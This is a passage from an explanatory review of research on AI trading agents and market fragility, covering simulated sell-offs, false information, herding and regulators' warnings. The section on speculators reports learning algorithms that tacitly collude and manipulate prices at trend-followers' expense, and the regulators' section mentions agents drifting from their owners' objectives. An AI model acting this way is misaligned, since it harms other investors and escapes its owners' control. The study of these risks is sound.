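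The agents' speed also affected the size of the falls. Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days for different clients. The agents produced falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large.

Selling could also feed on itself. If every 1% fall triggers sales that lower prices by a further κ%, the falls add up to

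first fall / (1 − κ),

so κ = 0.5 doubles the first fall. Under much harsher settings than the main version, with risk rules for every agent and price effects proportional to order size, Kohli estimated κ at only 0.06. This suggests that the simulated agents mostly sold together because they reacted to the same real turbulence, and much less because they reacted to one another's sales. An estimate over all days may understate the feedback in a crash, though. When Kohli made other investors withdraw more sharply under stress, agents drove prices away without limit in one of three runs.

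Kohli also replayed seven historical declines with agents holding 10% of the market. In 2020, the simulated fall from peak to trough was 8.6 percentage points deeper than the actual 39.7%. In 2008, it was 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and started buying again before the trough. The danger in this model is therefore greatest in fast crashes.

### A shared view and a shared selling rule

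Agents with the same view usually want to move money from one share to another, for example by selling share B to buy share A, which hardly moves the market as a whole. Agents with the same selling rule may disagree about every company but still all sell everything at once when volatility rises.

For this reason, market-wide falls in the simulation did not grow as more clients used the same model. Among agents that traded strongly on their views, the fall was 2.05% when views were independent and 1.44% when everyone used one provider.

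The square root in the price formula helps explain why a shared view could even reduce the fall. Suppose shared views have led agents to buy a net 4% of daily volume in share A and sell a net 4% in share B, so A is priced 0.2% too high and B 0.2% too low. A risk rule then makes the agents sell another 1% of volume in each. A is now √3 × 0.1%, or 0.173%, too high, and B is √5 × 0.1%, or 0.224%, too low. On average, the two shares fall by about 0.025%. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would have lowered both by 0.1%. If price effects were proportional to order size, the average fall would be the same in both cases.

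Measures that make views less alike therefore did nothing for market-wide falls, or made them slightly worse.

| Measure | Change in market-wide falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | 0% |
| More personal views | +6% |
| Random noise added to views (largest amount) | +12% |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' total daily trading after heavy flows | −35% |
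| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The noise also cost clients the equivalent of 2.3% a year, mostly because their agents traded far more. The combination in the last row had no measurable cost.

The best remedy depended on the rule. With volatility targets, giving agents different settings cut the falls by 65%, while slowing their orders cut them by 19%. All the agents see the same rise in volatility however slowly they trade, but with different settings they don't all respond at once. With loss limits, slower orders cut the falls by 34%, while different settings had no clear effect, perhaps because clients with different portfolios already reach their limits on different days.

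More personal views did reduce the other problem, crowding into the same shares. Among agents that traded strongly on their views, they cut distortions from crowding by 15% but increased market-wide falls by 17%. A regulator who promotes a wider choice of models could therefore reduce crowding and still be unprepared for a general sell-off.

Ross and colleagues were more pessimistic about shared errors. In their simulation, language-model traders facing adversarial information pushed the price five to seven times as far from its true value as random traders did. But their market had only one asset, so agents could not move money between shares, and a shared view of that asset was a view of the whole market. They also found that two capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company, which is another reason to doubt that adding providers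 would make views much more independent.

### False information in the simulated market

A false report can change what agents expect from the whole market, as the White House hoax did in 2013. Kohli simulated this by making agents expect lower returns for five days.

| Agents that received the false information | Largest fall caused |
|---|---|
| All agents, at current chatbot market shares | 1.22% |
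| All agents, with ten equal providers | 1.28% |
| Clients of a provider with 80% of the market | 1.05% |
| Clients of a provider with 40% | 0.67% |
| Clients of a provider with 10% | 0.19% |

Using a variety of providers limits the damage when one of them is at fault, for example because an attacker has tampered with its data feed, but it does not protect against a false story that every model reads. Combining slower orders, varied risk settings and a trading cap nearly halved the fall caused by such a story, from 1.22% to 0.64%, though none of these measures checks whether a story is true.

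Kohli put the false belief directly into the agents, so the simulation cannot show how many would have believed an actual article. In Wang and Saxena's tests, that number varied widely from stock to stock. Real agents would also differ in when they read the story and whether they saw the denial.

### Speculators that learn to exploit trend-followers

Kohli's agents sell together because a designer gave them similar rules. Goldstein, with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, studied algorithms that find their own strategies. Each simulated speculator keeps a table with an estimated payoff for every action in every market situation, and updates an entry after each trial:

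new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest result.

The number a sets the weight of new experience. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, exploring less often as time passes.

In the first study, algorithms acting as speculators with inside knowledge of a share's value learned to trade less aggressively. If they all trade aggressively, they push the price to the share's true value and compete away their profits. With little noise in the market, an algorithm that traded too much moved the price past a threshold, and the others then traded aggressively too, so it learned that restraint was more profitable. With a lot of noise, the algorithms reached a similar result by mistake, because a few unlucky losses made them give up aggressive trading for good. At moderate noise levels, they did not collude.

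The algorithms in the second study could also plan ahead, and they learned to manipulate prices. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $104. Informed speculators who stop buying at $104, having paid $102 on average, make $2 a share. If they instead keep buying until the price reaches $106, paying $103 on average, trend-followers may start buying too and raise it to $110. The speculators then sell at an average of $107 as the price falls back to $104, making $4 a share at the trend-followers' expense.

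Such a scheme is hard to sustain. As Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others once the price is far too high. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish one who refuses to take part. Human manipulators might need an agreement to overcome these problems, but the algorithms overcame them with more elaborate versions of the price thresholds from the first study. The price serves as a signal, because one speculator's early sale lowers it and the others respond. Over many trials, each algorithm learns from its own profits which behaviour provokes a costly response, so none has to communicate or intend to cooperate.

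This poses a legal problem because regulators investigating collusion have traditionally looked for communication or intent. Goldstein thinks that approach may have to change for algorithms.

The manipulation emerged when trend-following was strong, in a market where the traders who might correct the price had limited means. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) put a single optimized institution among 20,000 herding retail traders and also found cycles of manipulation. The cycles continued even without herding, but they disappeared when an order's effect on the price was proportional to its size. The essential condition therefore differs between the two models.

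AI agents could be among the victims. According to Kohli, language models extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people do when forecasting. An agent that forecasts this way would follow trends, so a speculator could mislead it without publishing anything.

### Herds that volatility does not reveal

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of trading algorithm on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. It rewarded a cautious "arbitrageur" for steady returns, a "manipulator" for frequent trading and a "herd-follower" for following recent price moves. The herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of heavy losses, and the manipulators had the fewest but longest.

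This is weak evidence about manipulation. The algorithms trained separately and their orders did not affect prices, so the manipulator could not manipulate the market. The findings also rest on one training run per setting and on visual inspection of charts.

A follow-up showed how much the missing price effects matter. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), herd-followers push the price further in the direction of its last move, while other traders push it back:

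return = β × direction of the last move + news.

The number β is positive if herding dominates and negative if the opposing traders do. If the push is as large as a typical piece of news, the herding market has an 84% probability of falling again after a fall, so a run of falls lasts 1/0.159, or 6.3, periods on average. In the other market the probability is 16%, and a run lasts 1.2 periods. Yet both markets have the same volatility, trading volume and share of falling periods.

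A herd-follower's own losses are still brief because it sells as soon as the price drops. The earlier study could therefore measure short losses for each agent and miss that their combined selling prolongs the market's decline.

Kohli's results also suggest that volatility is a poor warning sign. Yearly volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. Aldridge proposes checking how often a price move continues in the same direction. If the agents' effect on prices is as large as that of typical news, 27 observations are enough to distinguish herding from its opposite with at most a 5% chance of error. If the effect is a tenth as large, the test needs about 2,700 observations, and the market may have changed by then.

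### What the authorities fear

The Bank of England and the Dutch markets regulator have warned about similar mechanisms, but their warnings are judgements about what could happen, not model estimates. In June, the Bank's Breeden raised the concern that agents responding alike could amplify volatility in a crisis, particularly if their objectives had drifted from those their owners set. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to oversee every action an agent takes. Possible remedies included building public policy aims into agents' objectives and creating market-wide kill switches, similar to circuit breakers. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, says Reuters saw the speech as a possible change of course after years in which the Bank had considered existing rules sufficient.

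The Dutch regulator, AFM, is more specific about information. Its *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) lists poisoned data, correlated models and common data sources as risks to the whole market. AFM warns that firms can together produce feedback loops even when each follows sound practices. In its worst-case scenario, false information persists inside language models after its publisher has deleted it, and agents learn which sequences of trades move prices profitably without being trained to manipulate. AFM describes this as a thought experiment and does not consider it a realistic endpoint. It holds firms fully responsible for what their systems do, and wants a debate on whether authorities need further powers to act when models together disrupt a market.

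The simulations support parts of these warnings but are not fully independent of them, because Kohli cites earlier warnings from the Bank and other authorities as a reason for building the model. The model also complicates AFM's view of concentration and correlated models as one structural weakness. In Kohli's simulation, concentration worsened the failure of a single provider but not ordinary market-wide selling.

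### Assumptions that real data could check

| Assumption | What depends on it | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Price effects grow with the square root of order size | Kohli's effect of adoption; Zhou and colleagues' manipulation cycles | Prices before and after large groups of agent orders, including in crises |
| Half of agents have volatility targets and 30% have loss limits | Kohli's synchronized selling | Brokers' default settings, and how many customers keep them |
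| No investor anticipates the agents' sales | The size and length of Kohli's falls | Records of who buys when agents sell |
| Trend-following is strong and opposing traders have limited means | Dou and Goldstein's learned manipulation | Accounts' trades after price moves, and the money available to traders on the other side |
| A false belief reaches all of a provider's clients | Kohli's falls after false information | Logs of what agents read and ordered after real false reports |

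The assumption about other investors could be wrong in either direction. Investors who expect the agents to sell might wait to buy at a lower price, which would reduce the fall, or sell first, which would deepen it.

Kohli also built a warning index from agents' total orders, market volatility and the effect of orders on prices. In the test set held back from 240 simulated economies, the index explained 56% of the variation in later falls, while the concentration of providers explained none. But the same simulator produced both the index's inputs and the falls, so this result does not show that the index would work in a real market.

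A real test requires data on agents' orders, which according to Kohli do not yet exist at scale. Brokers with separate connections for outside agents could at least label the orders that arrive through them. The index needs only totals, so brokers would not have to reveal any customer's trades. Kohli proposes that brokers combine their totals under encryption and add a little random noise before a regulator sees them. In a simulation with 100,000 clients, the noise changed the estimated number of independent investors by a median of 0.2%.
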